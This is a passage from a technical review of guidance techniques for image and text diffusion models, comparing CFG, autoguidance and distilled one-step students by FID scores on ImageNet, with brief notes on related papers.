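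The best diffusion results took dozens of rounds, but a few rounds already helped considerably. EDM2-S reached an FID of 1.31 after three rounds, and EDM2-L matched the larger, CFG-guided EDM2-XXL after four. VAR needed only two rounds. Each round's final model was the best across different settings and training lengths. If "best" meant lowest FID, as seems likely, the final scores are somewhat optimistic. The paper reports neither precision nor recall, so the effect on variety is uncertain.

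Of the two methods, DDO has the stronger evidence that comparing real and generated images can beat CFG, because its gains are larger and it has a control for extra training. SCALE is simpler to train, since it needs no complete samples or repeated rounds, and it has been tested on text prompts. The DDO paper leaves text-to-image generation to future work. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since used the DDO loss for text generation.

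### Distilling a better teacher

Imitation is limited by the teacher, which need not use CFG. Sabour, Fidler and Kreis (2025), in *Align Your Flow*, distil a teacher that uses autoguidance, and say that they are the first to do so. At each noise level, the target velocity is

$$v + s\,\big(v - v^{\text{weak}}\big)$$

where $v^{\text{weak}}$ comes from a smaller, less trained model. The student takes $s$ as an input, with training values between 0 and 2, and learns to jump between any two noise levels. It therefore needs neither the weak model nor many steps during sampling.

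The next table gives FIDs for the small EDM2-S model on ImageNet. The CFG score at 64×64 comes from Zheng and colleagues.

| Sampler | Evaluations | 64×64 | 512×512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 126 | 1.48 | 2.23 |
| Autoguided teacher | 126 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Student | 1 | 2.98 | 3.32 |
| Student | 2 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| Student | 4 | 1.15 | 1.70 |

The student beats CFG while using only two evaluations to CFG's 126. It still performs worse than its teacher, but we can't tell from the results how much of that gap comes from taking fewer steps. At 64×64, recall is 0.66 for the four-step student and 0.69 for the teacher, so the student loses little variety.

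*Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024) notes that autoguidance lowered the FID of a large EDM model to 1.2, compared with 1.4 for CFG applied over a limited range of noise levels. But the paper found autoguidance harder to tune, because the developer has to choose the weak model as well as the scale. With distillation, the user doesn't have to run the weak model, but the developer still has to choose it before training.

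*Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a network with an encoder that summarises the noisy image and a decoder that makes the prediction. The decoder without the encoder's summary serves as the weak model, so the method doesn't need a separate one. Training strengthens the difference between the predictions with and without the summary, and also adjusts the encoder that creates this difference, so guidance adds no computation at inference.

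A model can also learn guidance over a limited interval without a teacher. Geng and colleagues' improved MeanFlow does this, but it only turns guidance on or off. *Guidance Is a Field, Not a Scalar* lets guidance vary by time, image region and video frame, and trains the network on its combined effect over the whole jump. The paper argues that a one-step model can therefore surpass a multi-step sampler, whose finite steps only approximate the same schedule. This requires the network to learn the combined effect accurately enough.

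For text, the choice of weak model seems especially important. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) found that autoguidance with an earlier checkpoint worked only if the checkpoint predated a rise in the entropy, or unpredictability, of the generated text. The best signals came from early probes whose text was quite poor. Distilling this probe guidance into a new model took fewer than 10,000 training steps.
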